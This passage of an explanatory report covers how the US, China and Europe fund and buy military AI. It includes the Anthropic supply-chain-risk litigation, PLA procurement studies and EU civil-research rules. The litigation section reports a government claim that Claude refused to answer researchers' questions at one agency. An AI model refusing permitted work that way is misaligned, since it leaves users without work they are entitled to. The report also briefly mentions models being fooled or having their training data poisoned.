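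The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in earlier work that the flexible agreements carry a risk of less accountability and transparency than ordinary contracts, and it repeats this warning in *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026). The DoD nonetheless chose this form in July 2025 for agreements worth up to $200 million each with four leading AI companies.

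On 1 May 2026 the department announced deals with seven companies to put AI on computer systems that hold classified information. SiliconANGLE's *Pentagon inks AI procurement deals with seven companies, leaves out Anthropic* (2026) lists them as Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX and Reflection AI, a start-up that had not yet announced a commercial product. Staff are to use the companies' products through GenAI.mil, an internal website that more than 1.3 million DoD personnel had already used. The announcement did not make clear which products the deals covered.

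### Slow purchases and unused prototypes

GAO reviewed 13 AI purchases, four at the DoD and nine at three civilian agencies, and read 44 contracts and agreements from September 2018 to February 2025. The sample is too small to represent all federal buying, but officials at every agency GAO spoke to described the same difficulties. They had too few data scientists and software engineers to judge what vendors offered, and they struggled to write requirements, test systems early and work out what AI should cost.

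Government officials also found normal purchasing too slow. Those on Project Linchpin, which builds the Army's shared infrastructure for AI, said the usual plan of five years of development followed by years of maintenance does not suit AI. Senior officials at the Department of Veterans Affairs said an ordinary contract can take two years to award, by which time the technology is no longer innovative.

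Agencies also have trouble settling who owns data and software. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite and aerial images, is now responsible for part of Maven. Its officials found it hard to decide how much of the data and intellectual property to secure before signing a contract. They held a two-day meeting with lawyers and contracting staff, and still wanted more training afterwards. A buyer without these rights may have to go back to the same supplier for every change. GAO had earlier found that the DoD had failed to get the data rights it needed for weapons, which reduced readiness and raised maintenance costs.

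GAO found that none of the four agencies required staff to record what they had learned from buying AI, so one office could repeat another's mistakes with contract terms or testing. It recommended that the agencies add this requirement, and the DoD agreed to change its policy nine years after Maven began.

Flexible agreements produce prototypes faster but do not put them into service. By early 2019 the Defense Innovation Unit had signed nearly 100 prototype contracts, and the DoD reported that "several" had been transferred to the armed forces. Many of the others were recent, which partly explains the low number. But even a working prototype does not enter service until one of the armed forces includes money for it in its own budget.

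### The strategy of January 2026

Pentagon leaders accepted that the department was behind. Emil Michael, its head of research and engineering, said that it had long made too little use of AI, according to Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*. The new AI strategy, a six-page memo that Pete Hegseth signed on 9 January 2026, aims at an "AI-first" force. The Department of War (2026) ordered seven projects, each with one responsible leader, monthly progress reports and a first demonstration within six months:

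- Swarm Forge, to find and test new ways of fighting with AI and against it
- Agent Network, AI agents that help commanders manage a battle, from planning to the strike
- Ender's Foundry, better simulations
- Open Arsenal, to turn technical intelligence into weapons in hours instead of years
- Project Grant, which concerns deterrence
- GenAI.mil, to give commercial AI models to three million staff
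- Enterprise Agents, for office work

The other orders deal with the problems that GAO found. New models should reach users within 30 days of their public release, and the ability to do this becomes a main criterion for choosing suppliers. A "Barrier Removal Board" meets monthly and can waive any requirement that is not in a statute. The memo lists testing, certification, contracting and hiring rules among the possible "blockers". In 2018 the department had promised to pioneer new ways of testing AI and fund research on systems less prone to accidents. Under Hegseth it decided that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

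The memo does not mention universities. The academic partnerships of 2018 may continue, since DARPA and the research offices still run their own programmes, but the plan relies on companies' investment and models. The plan also creates a new link to civilian science, because the DoD will draw on the computing platform of the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy programme that uses AI to speed up scientific research.

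Hegseth gave the DoD 180 days to write permission for "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services, and told it to use models without restrictions that might limit lawful military applications. Soon, contractors could no longer sell the DoD an AI model and keep their own list of forbidden uses.

### The dispute with Anthropic

The DoD had used the AI company Anthropic's model Claude in military operations since 2024, according to a court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic refused to let the department use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, and negotiations failed.

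On 27 February 2026 Hegseth announced that the DoD would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and he made the formal decision on 3 March. The label lets the government exclude a supplier's products from defence contracts because they might enable spying or sabotage. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. The DoD cancelled its contracts, began to remove Claude and barred other contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor. It also wanted Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's running history of the case, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

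Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two statutes that are challenged in different courts. In August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for the company and permanently blocked the first designation. Its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) called the government's evidence "slim". The judge found that the designation was retaliation for Anthropic's public statements about AI.

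On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, reached the opposite result on the second designation by two votes to one, largely because the statutes differ. As Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains, the law in the California case covers the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a system. The law in the Washington case covers the risk that "any person" will sabotage or otherwise manipulate it. The majority held that the Washington law does not require bad intent. The dissenting judge thought that it did, according to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

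The DoD had argued that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. It pointed out that Claude had declined to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had objected that a planned operation would break its terms of use. The majority found the concern reasonable. It also accepted that Anthropic could influence the model by training and updating it, although the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the model once the DoD had installed it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an account by another law firm, adds that Anthropic had resolved Claude's refusals. On free speech, the majority saw no causal link between Anthropic's public statements and the designation, which it attributed to the failed contract talks.

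The second designation therefore remains in force while the first is blocked. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Such requests rarely succeed, but Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) expects the court to grant this one because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

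The dispute also bears on how easily the DoD can replace a leading supplier. The department signed with seven other companies within ten weeks of Hegseth's announcement, so it had alternatives. But SiliconANGLE mentioned reports that the department was using Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking ability, despite the ban. If those reports are right, the DoD found at least one capability hard to get elsewhere.

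### The case for the system and the case against it

Supporters of the system can point first to accountability. Congress votes the money, anyone can read the calls for proposals, and auditors check the purchases. Widder and colleagues could write their critique only because the DoD publishes what it wants from researchers. Contracts with companies are much less open, because less information is public under flexible agreements, parts of the 2026 strategy are in classified annexes, and a board can waive the department's own rules. This is an argument for more disclosure in purchasing, but it doesn't count against research grants.

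Supporters also argue that participation is voluntary. No scientist has to apply for a DoD grant, and Google left Maven and later came back. Critics reply that refusing is harder for a researcher whose university depends on the DoD for a large share of its budget. Anthropic contends that the September ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The government answers that a military cannot rely on a supplier who may object to a lawful mission. That is a good reason for the DoD to buy from someone else, which a voluntary system allows, but the designation also restricts which products other companies may use in their defence work.

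The third argument, which the DoD made in 2018, is that steady grants keep good academics in universities, where they train students whom civilian employers will also hire. This is plausible, since a scientist with secure funding has less reason to leave for a company, but it is hard to test because the department did not say how many academics it hoped to keep. The teaching also has a military purpose, since the fellowship aims to train people for the defence workforce. The promise also depends on the strategy behind it, and the 2026 strategy contains nothing like it.

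Widder and colleagues argue that the system steers open science towards war. They also argue that the label "basic research" gives scientists "moral wiggle room", a way to take the money without thinking about its purpose. Defenders can answer that researchers also influence the military, since officials took up deep learning only after universities and companies had made it succeed. They can add that published methods are available to hospitals as much as to armies, and that mathematicians often cannot foresee how their methods will be used.

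These answers are somewhat convincing for the most general work, but less so for calls that name artillery targeting or the battlefield as a use, because there the scientist can foresee at least one application. Pointing out that basic research is a tiny part of the DoD's R&D budget does not help much either, since even a tiny part of that budget can be a large part of a university's income.

Which side is right depends on what the same scientists would have studied with civilian money. If they would have done much the same work, DoD grants mostly add funds to open science and give the military an early view of the results. If they would have chosen other subjects, the grants change what everyone learns. The calls for proposals cannot settle this. Comparing the later work of applicants who narrowly won and narrowly missed DoD grants would come closer to an answer.

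## China: military-civil fusion in AI

China's leaders have made cooperation between the civilian and defence sectors a national policy, called military-civil fusion, so that the same technology, people and facilities serve both. The DoD, by contrast, draws on civilian AI through grants and contracts, which scientists and companies can mostly refuse.

The idea of military-civil fusion is much older than the AI strategies. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), a report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, traces it to the end of the Mao era. In 1978 Deng Xiaoping encouraged state-owned arms makers to produce civilian goods as well, to help the economy and become more efficient. President Hu Jintao introduced military-civil fusion in 2007, and Xi Jinping made it a central part of defence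 policy. Deng mostly wanted the arms industry to help the civilian economy, while Xi also wants the People's Liberation Army (PLA) to draw on civilian companies and laboratories, and wants those companies to compete with the old arms makers.

### The military provisions of the 2017 plan

The State Council applied this policy to AI in one paragraph of its 2017 plan. In DigiChina's translation, the paragraph tells officials to:

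- set up regular communication between research institutes, universities, companies and the defence industry
- convert military results to civilian use, and civilian results to military use
- use AI to support command and decision-making, war-gaming (literally "military deduction") and defence equipment
- guide AI from the defence sector towards civilian uses
- encourage civilian researchers to take part in major defence projects
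- strengthen technical standards for military and civilian AI
- open research platforms and bases to shared use

The State Council wanted military and civilian users to share the platforms, which include open-source software, computing centres, test environments for drones and driverless vehicles, and public datasets. A company that makes delivery robots and a company that makes military vehicles could then test their navigation software in the same simulator. Standards also matter because an army can connect a commercial product to its own equipment more cheaply if both use the same data formats.

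Two of the seven instructions would transfer military technology to civilian use, so the paragraph is not only a plan to militarise civilian science. It is also weak as an order, because its verbs are mostly "promote", "encourage" and "guide", and it sets no budget or deadline and makes no particular official responsible.

### Party bodies, funds and tenders

The State Council put a high-level group on science reform in charge of coordinating the plan. The science ministry was to run the office carrying it out, and a new committee of experts was to advise. No military body appears in the plan's chapter on these arrangements. The main military counterpart is the Science and Technology Commission of the Central Military Commission, the body that commands the PLA. The Science and Technology Commission became a separate office in the military reforms that began in 2015.

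State-owned defence companies act as intermediaries between these offices and the laboratories. China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), which makes radars and command systems, has dozens of research institutes and hundreds of commercial subsidiaries. One of its jobs under the policy is to bring civilian technology into military electronics. The industry ministry oversees seven universities, known as the "Seven Sons of National Defence", that also do much of the research.

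The government supports the policy financially through guidance funds, in which a public body invests in companies and tries to attract private investors. An example is Sichuan Tengden, a drone maker founded in 2016 by a former deputy director at a state institute that designs combat aircraft. The regional governments of Fujian and Guangxi invested heavily in the company. Tengden later sold its TB-001, a medium-sized combat drone, to the PLA's Rocket Force, which has flown it on reconnaissance missions around Japan and Taiwan. McFaul and colleagues call this one of the first known cases of a company outside the state sector supplying the PLA with a complete weapons system.

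The PLA makes most of its ordinary purchases through tenders. A unit publishes a requirement or asks for proposals, companies bid, and the unit announces the winner. Sometimes it picks a supplier without competition. Even a small public contract is worth winning, because it can lead to private invitations with higher profit margins, and registered military suppliers can get subsidies.

### Tianjin's action plan

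Local governments turn the national policy into projects. Tianjin, a port city near Beijing with the rank of a province, published a 2018–2020 action plan for military-civil fusion in "intelligent technologies", partly to carry out the national AI plan. CSET, which summarised Tianjin's plan in English, counts it among the most detailed of many such local plans.

Much of it is about connecting institutions. The city was to work more closely with the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences on drones and operating systems and set up a joint innovation centre with it. Two PLA universities were to cooperate with two research institutes in the city's Binhai district. The national science ministry and the Central Military Commission's science body were to guide a new platform through which local companies could bid for PLA research and production contracts. Officials called this a "through train" for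 civilian firms. Another platform was to open major defence facilities and laboratories to private companies "in an orderly way".

The plan also includes a project to use machine learning to interpret brain activity. It was expected to produce a wheelchair that a disabled person could steer by thought, a brain-controlled automatic sniper rifle and brain-controlled unmanned vehicles. Further sales were expected in medicine and entertainment. Other projects were a robot that strips rust from ships' hulls and a supercomputer processor with at least 256 cores for scientific computing and deep learning. A test centre for connected sensors, based on research at the National University of Defense Technology, was to serve the PLA as well as traffic systems, homes for the elderly and smart buildings. These projects carry out the State Council's instruction to convert results in both directions between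 civilian and military use, and a few do so within a single product line.

Many other items have little to do with AI, such as welding rocket tanks, making optical fibre and recycling plastic. Tianjin already had a large aerospace industry, and its officials may have put existing work under a label that Beijing favoured.

CSET notes that the plan does not explain how the city would pay for its goals. Officials were to seek central government subsidies, use the Haihe Industry Fund, a local investment fund, encourage banks to help and let companies issue bonds, but the summary gives no amounts. Local leaders were to meet regularly to review progress, with few details on how they would judge it. The plan is therefore good evidence of what local officials wanted to connect, but provides little evidence of how much they connected.

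### What the PLA bought in 2020

Contracts are better evidence than plans because a buyer has committed money. *Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021), another CSET study, collected 66,207 procurement records that PLA units and state-owned defence companies published between 30 March and 1 December 2020. Of these, 18,354 were public announcements of equipment contracts. The study searched the contract names for 14 terms, such as "intelligent", "unmanned" and "algorithm", and got 523 results. It then removed 180 that had nothing to do with AI, such as contracts for military education that matched the word "learning". The remaining 343 made up 1.9% of the public equipment contracts.

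About 35% of the AI contracts were for intelligent or autonomous vehicles, mostly aircraft, and 18% were for intelligence and surveillance. Maintenance and logistics accounted for 11%, information and electronic warfare for 8%, and simulation and training for 6%. Only 4% were for command and control, the first military use listed in the 2017 plan, but the authors think that the most important projects of this kind are secret. In a case of spin-on, one of the public projects went to 4Paradigm, among China's largest suppliers of business AI, to provide the Ground Force with a decision-making model for battalion and company commanders.

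The records listed 273 suppliers. Of these, 166 (61%) were private companies, about a quarter were subsidiaries of state-owned enterprises, and 9% were universities. Two-thirds of the private companies had been founded since 2010, and most had fewer than 50 employees. No supplier won more than four contracts. The typical private supplier had founders with science or engineering degrees from elite universities, an office in an innovation park run by a university or the local Party, and regular contracts from the police, the PLA or the state arms makers. Many had also received equipment, staff, information or capital from the state, directly or indirectly, so private ownership did not guarantee independence from the government.

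A contract with a private company also does not always mean that Chinese civilian research has reached the military. Beijing Zhongtian Yonghua, which won a contract for intelligent sensor equipment, is mainly a distributor of American and Japanese measuring instruments. A purchase from such a dealer is evidence about the PLA's access to imports.

The study's count of AI contracts also excludes about a quarter of the 66,207 records because they were confidential or secret. The names of the public contracts were often vague, and Chinese engineers tend to use the words for unmanned and autonomous systems interchangeably, so some of the "intelligent" vehicles may have been ordinary remote-controlled drones. Contracts with a published price averaged $240,000, and the largest was worth $3 million, so the sample probably misses the major weapons programmes.

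CSET concluded that military-civil fusion was helping the PLA acquire commercial technology. The contracts fit that conclusion, but they come from eight months of one year, so they can't show whether private firms won a smaller share before the policy.

### The suppliers of 2023 and 2024

McFaul and colleagues repeated the exercise with more data and were more cautious about causes. They gathered 2,857 AI-related award notices that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. They sorted the notices with keyword lists and a language model, and a person resolved any disagreements between the two. They defined AI broadly, including language models, drones, virtual reality and data processing.

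The notices named 3,789 organisations that had bid, of which 1,560 won at least one contract. The study examined the websites and business registrations of the 338 that won two or more, counting a subsidiary's contracts towards its parent. It sorted these organisations into state-owned enterprises, research institutions and "nontraditional vendors", meaning companies that do not declare state ownership. The 243 nontraditional vendors made up nearly three-quarters of the 338 and won 764 contracts, more than either of the other groups.

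The money was distributed very differently:

| Type of supplier | Organisations with two or more awards | Total value of contracts with a published price | Average value | Share of recorded bids that won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned enterprises | 40 | $242.9 million | $747,340 | 63% |
| Companies without declared state ownership | 243 | $100.8 million | $170,048 | 61% |
| Research institutions | 55 | $43.4 million | $161,438 | 61% |

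State-owned enterprises were 12% of these suppliers and received about 63% of the money in notices that listed a price. The actual shares of the money may differ somewhat, because about a fifth of the notices for both kinds of company and 36% of those for research institutions listed no price.

The individual organisations that won the most contracts also tended to have old ties to the military. Eleven of the top fifteen winners were state-owned enterprises or defence-linked research institutions. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and its institutes won 92 contracts, and CETC won 90. The Seven Sons won 114 between them, including 33 won by Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an. Among the companies without declared state ownership, only iFlytek Digital, which sells speech and translation software, reached 20.

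The authors argue that the similar success rates of the three groups challenge the idea that state-owned enterprises face little competition. This part of the evidence is weak. As the authors acknowledge, many failed bids are missing because a notice lists at most the three strongest. The comparison also covers only organisations that had already won at least twice, which raises every group's success rate and leaves out the many small companies that bid and lost or never bid.

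The label on the largest group is also weak because it relies on companies' own disclosures. iFlytek Digital belonged to iFlytek, a large AI company with links to the Chinese Academy of Sciences, until 2021. After that, iFlytek executives turned out to be among its ultimate owners. McFaul and colleagues expect that many other companies in the group have indirect or hidden ties to the state. The 243 companies are good evidence that the PLA buys from many young firms outside the old arms industry, but weaker evidence that those firms are private and independent.

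Civilian universities are a clearer case of civilian research reaching the military, because they won contracts for specific tools with a military use, well past the stage of basic research. Shanghai Jiao Tong University won 15 contracts and Tsinghua University won seven, one of them for software that generates virtual targets for drones. Both had known links to defence companies. East China Normal University, which an Australian think tank had rated a low risk for military ties, won five, including one for software that helps unmanned vehicles interpret their surroundings.

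Whether military-civil fusion caused any of this is uncertain, as the study acknowledges. The policy opened defence purchasing to civilian companies, and 73 of the 243 companies were founded from 2015 to 2017, when the government was promoting it. But China's whole technology sector grew quickly in those years, and young AI firms might have sold to the PLA anyway. The number of notices rose from 1,039 in the last eight months of 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024. That increase may reflect greater demand from the PLA more than easier entry for companies.

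The suppliers' locations allow a rough test of the local plans. Beijing had 97 suppliers, followed by Jiangsu and Sichuan with 27 each, Shaanxi with 23 and Guangdong with 20. Tianjin was not among the leaders, although it had one of the most detailed fusion plans in the country. A company with its headquarters in Beijing can do its work in Tianjin, but the pattern suggests that suppliers gather where the arms industry and technology companies already are, and that a city plan does little to move them.

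### What Chinese defence experts complain about

To adopt AI, the PLA has to get the systems working in its units as well as buy them. For *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, Bresnick (2024) read 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and studied the 59 that discussed obstacles. Twenty were by people at PLA institutions, 16 by engineers and researchers in the defence industry and 12 by academics at other universities. Most of the writers believed the United States was ahead.

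PLA experts often complained about their data. Writers at the Dalian Naval Academy reported that some military data was still on paper and that staff seldom digitised it. Others said that different parts of the PLA struggled to share data. China has not fought a war for more than four decades, so it has little combat data. Exercises are smaller and less intense than real fighting, and a program trained on them may fail in battle. Some PLA experts looked to military-civil fusion for a solution and wanted commercial data companies to help.

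Testing was another worry, because nobody can test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might meet, the tests are expensive and can be dangerous, and the PLA lacked common standards for them. One article described equipment development as happening in "scattered and chaotic conditions". Those conditions make it hard to connect a drone from one supplier to a command system from another, and the problem may get worse as the number of suppliers grows.

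The experts also doubted that soldiers could trust the systems. They wrote that neural networks cannot explain their decisions, that an enemy can fool them with altered images or corrupt their training data, and that an unreliable system could start or escalate a war. Some pointed out that AI cannot tell combatants from civilians. American officials have raised similar concerns.

The articles show what experts believed, and they may not have known about secret projects. Some may have exaggerated the problems to attract funding, while others may have kept quiet for fear of punishment. Bresnick also counted recommendations as signs of weakness in the PLA, because criticizing it openly can damage a career. One article, from a laboratory at Tsinghua, described China's military AI as "still in its infancy", which Bresnick thinks may be too harsh. Much has changed since 2022, particularly in language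 models.

Evidence on PLA purchasing comes mostly from foreign analysts. In the past, only state-owned defence companies were eligible for most major weapons contracts, which the PLA usually awarded without competition. McFaul and colleagues report that new companies still face high barriers and that the state enterprises remain protected, especially in large weapons programmes. Bresnick's *China Bets Big on Military AI* suggests that the PLA may also have too few technically skilled staff, and that its centralised decision-making may prevent commanders from making good use of AI advice. According to CSBA's *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead*, the PLA has adopted neither a definition of nor a formal plan for "intelligentization", its term for the transformation of warfare through AI and automation.

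### One merged system, or an aspiration

Some observers, though not all, treat China's civilian and defence sectors as one system, in which the PLA can obtain whatever a civilian laboratory or company develops. On this view, foreigners should regard any Chinese AI partner as a possible supplier to the PLA. Such concerns have already ended some research partnerships. In September 2024 a US House committee reported that federal research money had gone to people and institutions close to China's defence sector. The University of Michigan then ended its partnership with Shanghai Jiao Tong, and the University of California, Berkeley, ended its partnership with Tsinghua.

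Others think China has only partly achieved its ambition. In *Overtaking on the Curve?*, Lee accepts that China understands the military importance of AI and has a well-funded system for developing it. But he reports that most Chinese analysts and many foreign ones consider the PLA far from revolutionary uses of the technology and still struggling to reform its institutions.

The two sides partly disagree about what counts as success. Fusion is a reality if it means that young companies and civilian universities can sell AI to the PLA, and the 1,560 winners of 2023 and 2024 are strong evidence of this. Tengden's combat drone and East China Normal's software for unmanned vehicles also show that the policy has not simply failed. There is little public evidence of fusion in the more demanding sense, in which the best civilian AI moves easily into the PLA's main weapons. The contracts are small,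 state enterprises receive most of the money, and the major programmes are largely closed to newcomers. Experts also complain that the PLA's services struggle to share data with one another, which suggests that the country does not yet work as one system.

Secrecy limits both arguments. The most advanced projects are probably classified, so the public notices may understate how much the PLA gets from civilian companies. They could also overstate the importance of newcomers if the secret contracts go mainly to trusted state enterprises.

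The United States also buys military technology from private firms. According to CSET's notes on the Tianjin plan, Chinese writers cite it as the model of military-civil fusion because American technology companies supply the armed forces and adapt military inventions for civilian markets. China differs more in the role of the state, which instructs civilian institutions to cooperate, gives many suppliers capital or staff, and owns the companies that receive most of the money. Award notices can't show how much pressure companies face to take part, because they list the companies that bid but not those that would have preferred not to.

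### The policy in 2025 and 2026

Chinese leaders now use the phrase "military-civil fusion" less often in public. McFaul and colleagues, writing in September 2025, could not say why, but they found that the government's goals for reforming the defence sector had not changed. Xi's stated aim is an "integrated national strategic system", in which the civilian and defence sectors together strengthen the country's economy, technology and armed forces. Fewer mentions of the old phrase in official documents therefore do not show that the policy has ended.

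In 2020 the Strategic Support Force, the PLA's branch for space, cyber and electronic warfare, was the second-largest buyer in the CSET sample, behind a state-owned rocket and satellite maker. Three forces, for information support, cyberspace and aerospace, have since replaced it.

In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined thousands of the PLA's public requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024, the same years as the award notices. They focused on command, communications, intelligence and targeting, and found that the PLA was seeking AI for every domain of warfare. The requests cover drone swarms, tools for making deepfakes and systems that make decisions on their own, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*.

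CSET also reports that the PLA is building prototypes and buying on short timetables, which would help it avoid the slow purchasing that has hampered other armed forces. But the PLA still seeks advanced chips designed in the United States, despite American export controls, and uses language models that Chinese developers trained on American hardware. China's civilian sector does not yet make enough of the best chips for its own needs, which limits what it can pass on to the military.

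## Rules that keep public research money civilian

China's leaders tell civilian and defence institutions to share their work, and the US Department of Defense pays university scientists directly. The European Union, many German universities and Japan's national science council have instead tried to keep public research away from the military. An EU law limits what the EU's research budget can fund, German "civil clauses" limit what a university's own staff may work on, and in Japan, scientists made a pledge on behalf of their profession.

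### The civil-applications rule in the EU

Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, runs from 2021 to 2027 and funds individual scientists, teams from several countries and young companies, mostly through open competitions. Article 7 of its founding law requires this work to have "an exclusive focus on civil applications" (EUR-Lex, 2025). The same article forbids moving money between the civilian programme, which has about €86.1 billion, and the EU's defence research programme.

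The previous programme, Horizon 2020, had the same rule. In 2018 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed loosening it for Horizon Europe, so that the programme would not have to focus exclusively on civil uses. The European Parliament and the member governments restored the strict wording.

Many AI methods have both civil and military uses, so applicants need to know what "exclusive" means in practice. According to the European Commission's *Guidance note — Research with an exclusive focus on civil applications* (2021), eligibility depends on the intended use. The programme cannot fund research meant for a military application, but it can fund work on a dual-use technology if the team intends it for civil use. For example, software that finds boats in satellite images could help a coastguard find people in distress or a navy find enemy ships. A team could win a grant for the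 first use but not the second, even if the code were nearly identical.

Military organisations can also join EU research projects, provided the research is civilian. Defence research laboratories from Britain, Sweden and Norway have done so. Navies can work on maritime surveillance because many also fight crime and rescue people at sea.

Applicants confirm in the proposal that the work is exclusively civil and that they will obtain any export licences they need for dual-use items. Expert reviewers check that the work is civil during the scientific review, and officials can check both commitments again while the project is running. The guidance describes no check after the project ends. Reviewers also rely heavily on the team's own account of its purpose, so the rule is much better at stopping openly military projects than at detecting unstated military aims.

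### The European Defence Fund

The European Defence Fund, the EU's defence research programme, began in 2021. It pays organisations from different countries to research and develop military technology together. By law it must focus exclusively on defence, just as the civilian programme must focus exclusively on civilian uses.

Official figures for its budget differ. The current text of the law gives €9.45 billion for 2021 to 2027, about 11% of the civilian sum. The Council of the EU gives an initial budget of nearly €7.3 billion and mentions a mid-term revision, which probably explains part of the gap. The Commission still used the lower figure in 2026.

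The European Defence Fund awards about €1 billion a year. In its latest round the Commission chose 57 projects from 410 proposals, according to The Brussels Times' *EU defence fund channels €1 billion into drones, cyber and Eastern Flank* (2026). Research projects got €332 million, and projects to develop military equipment and other capabilities got €675 million.

Many European governments also keep military research separate from civilian science, funding it at a restricted group of institutes and universities, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm.

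### How the EU is loosening the rule

The war in Ukraine weakened support for this separation. In January 2024 the Commission published a white paper, meant to open a policy debate, that called for a special effort to promote research with both civil and military aims. Altmann, Amaldi and colleagues (2025), in *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses at universities*, oppose that change and fear that the money would come out of civilian science. In March 2025 the Commission proposed in its rearmament plan, ReArm Europe, that the European Innovation Council, the part of Horizon Europe that backs risky inventions and start-ups, should invest in dual-use technology.

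The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2653*, which became law in December 2025, keeps the civil-applications rule but makes two exceptions, both in the European Innovation Council's Accelerator, which supports small companies. Ordinary Accelerator projects may now have potential dual-use applications if they also advance civilian use. Companies that want to scale up can get investment directly for critical defence technologies. Legislators argued that defence start-ups struggle to find private investors and that the European Defence Fund was too small, rigid and slow to help them. The Fund also could not buy shares in companies.

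The exceptions cover only a small part of the programme. The Innovation Council has about a tenth of the civilian budget, and the Accelerator is only one of its schemes. In June 2026 the EU opened a €100 million call for defence companies that want to grow (EUbusiness, *EU launches EUR 100m defence scale up call*, 2026).

Another part of the December law may matter more for AI. It extends the Digital Europe Programme, which helps to spread digital technology, to dual-use projects and "AI gigafactories", very large computing centres for training AI models. Legislators wanted these centres to speed up the use of AI in defence technologies. A research team whose grant is restricted to civilian work may therefore train its models on computers without that restriction.

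The next research programme, due to start in 2028, would go much further. The Commission proposed it in July 2025, with a budget of €175 billion. Ekaterina Zaharieva, the research commissioner, said it would be "open to dual use by default" and called the division between civil and defence applications "very often artificial", according to Science|Business. The Commission had earlier planned to exempt only the Innovation Council from the civilian rule.

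EU member governments agreed their position on most of the Horizon Europe proposal in June 2026. The Council of the EU's *Horizon Europe Package* (2026) leaves the exclusive focus on civil applications out of the programme's principles. Some calls would be only for dual-use technologies, and others could also support them. The European Innovation Council would back defence start-ups. Its part of the programme would have €38.8 billion, more than three times as much as now, though the governments have not yet agreed on the sums.

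Defence research would still have its own programme. Austria, a neutral country, pressed for purely military research to be funded elsewhere and for the civilian programme to cover peace and conflict research, according to OTS's *Holzleitner* (2026).

Members of the European Parliament are divided. Eszter Lakos welcomed the end of "40 years of a purely civilian focus", Science|Business reported. Christian Ehler, who leads the Parliament's work on the new law, said he was "relatively sceptical" about merging civil and military research. René Repasi, a Social Democrat, questioned whether a bigger budget was "such a great gift" if it limited how scientists could work, according to Science|Business' *Plan to fund defence-linked research risks damaging openness, academic autonomy and simplification*.

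On 25 November 2026 the Parliament approved its negotiating mandate, so talks with the governments can now begin. The vote did not adopt the programme, as Mediafax's *Șapte programe de finanțare din viitorul buget al UE intră în negocieri* reports. Every member state must also agree to the EU's overall budget for 2028 to 2034. The current rule, with its two exceptions, applies until the end of 2027.

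### Civil clauses at German universities

A civil clause is a commitment by a university or research institute to work only for civil and peaceful purposes. More than 70 German institutions have one, according to a count cited by Altmann and colleagues. The wording varies. DESY, a large physics laboratory in Hamburg, commits itself to research that is peaceful and serves civil society. The Academy of Media Arts Cologne, which adopted its clause in 2024, refuses to take part in art, science or research that serves war. People can disagree about what counts as peaceful, for example whether software that helps a country shoot down incoming drones does. Some clauses are voluntary declarations by universities, and others are part of laws on universities.

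The first civil clause dates from 1946, when the Technical University of Berlin reopened under Allied occupation. Its predecessor had worked on Germany's V2 rockets, and the occupying powers banned military research at the new university. The university's senate reaffirmed the ban in 1991. A nuclear research centre in Karlsruhe adopted a clause in 1956, also under pressure from the Allies. Most later clauses came from long debates among researchers, students and staff, and students at Frankfurt voted on theirs.

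Germany does military research despite its civil clauses, which mostly determine where that research happens. The defence ministry has paid for such work at partly civilian institutes, including those of the Fraunhofer Society, since the mid-1950s.

Pressure to weaken or drop the clauses comes mainly from governments and their advisers:

- In March 2024 the federal research ministry called for closer cooperation between civilian and military research, with funding to encourage it.
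- The same year, the government's expert commission on research and innovation proposed ending the separation between the two.
- Bavaria passed a law in 2024 that pushes universities to cooperate with the armed forces and rules out civil clauses.

Some research institutions also have doubts. DESY's directors opened a discussion in June 2024 about whether the laboratory should allow military research, and opponents started a petition against it. A joint committee of the German Research Foundation, which funds university science, and the national academy of sciences considers civil clauses too narrow for dual-use problems and prefers ethics commissions that advise researchers case by case. It also warns that some clauses may conflict with the constitution, which protects freedom of research. That objection is somewhat convincing when a clause stops a professor who wants to do military research,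 but a law like Bavaria's also takes a choice away from universities.

### The Japanese pledge

Japanese scientists founded the Science Council of Japan in 1949 as an independent body under the prime minister's office. In 1950 it declared that it would never take part in research for war, and in 1967 it made a similar statement about military research.

The defence ministry tested this commitment in 2015, when its procurement agency began to fund university research directly. The new fund supports projects likely to help develop defence equipment. In 2017, after a long debate among academics, the council reaffirmed both earlier statements. It objected that the fund had "many problems due to these governmental interventions into research", and wanted more money for civilian fields, where scientists can choose their own subjects and publish freely. Japan's first AI strategy, from the same year,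 also left out the armed forces.

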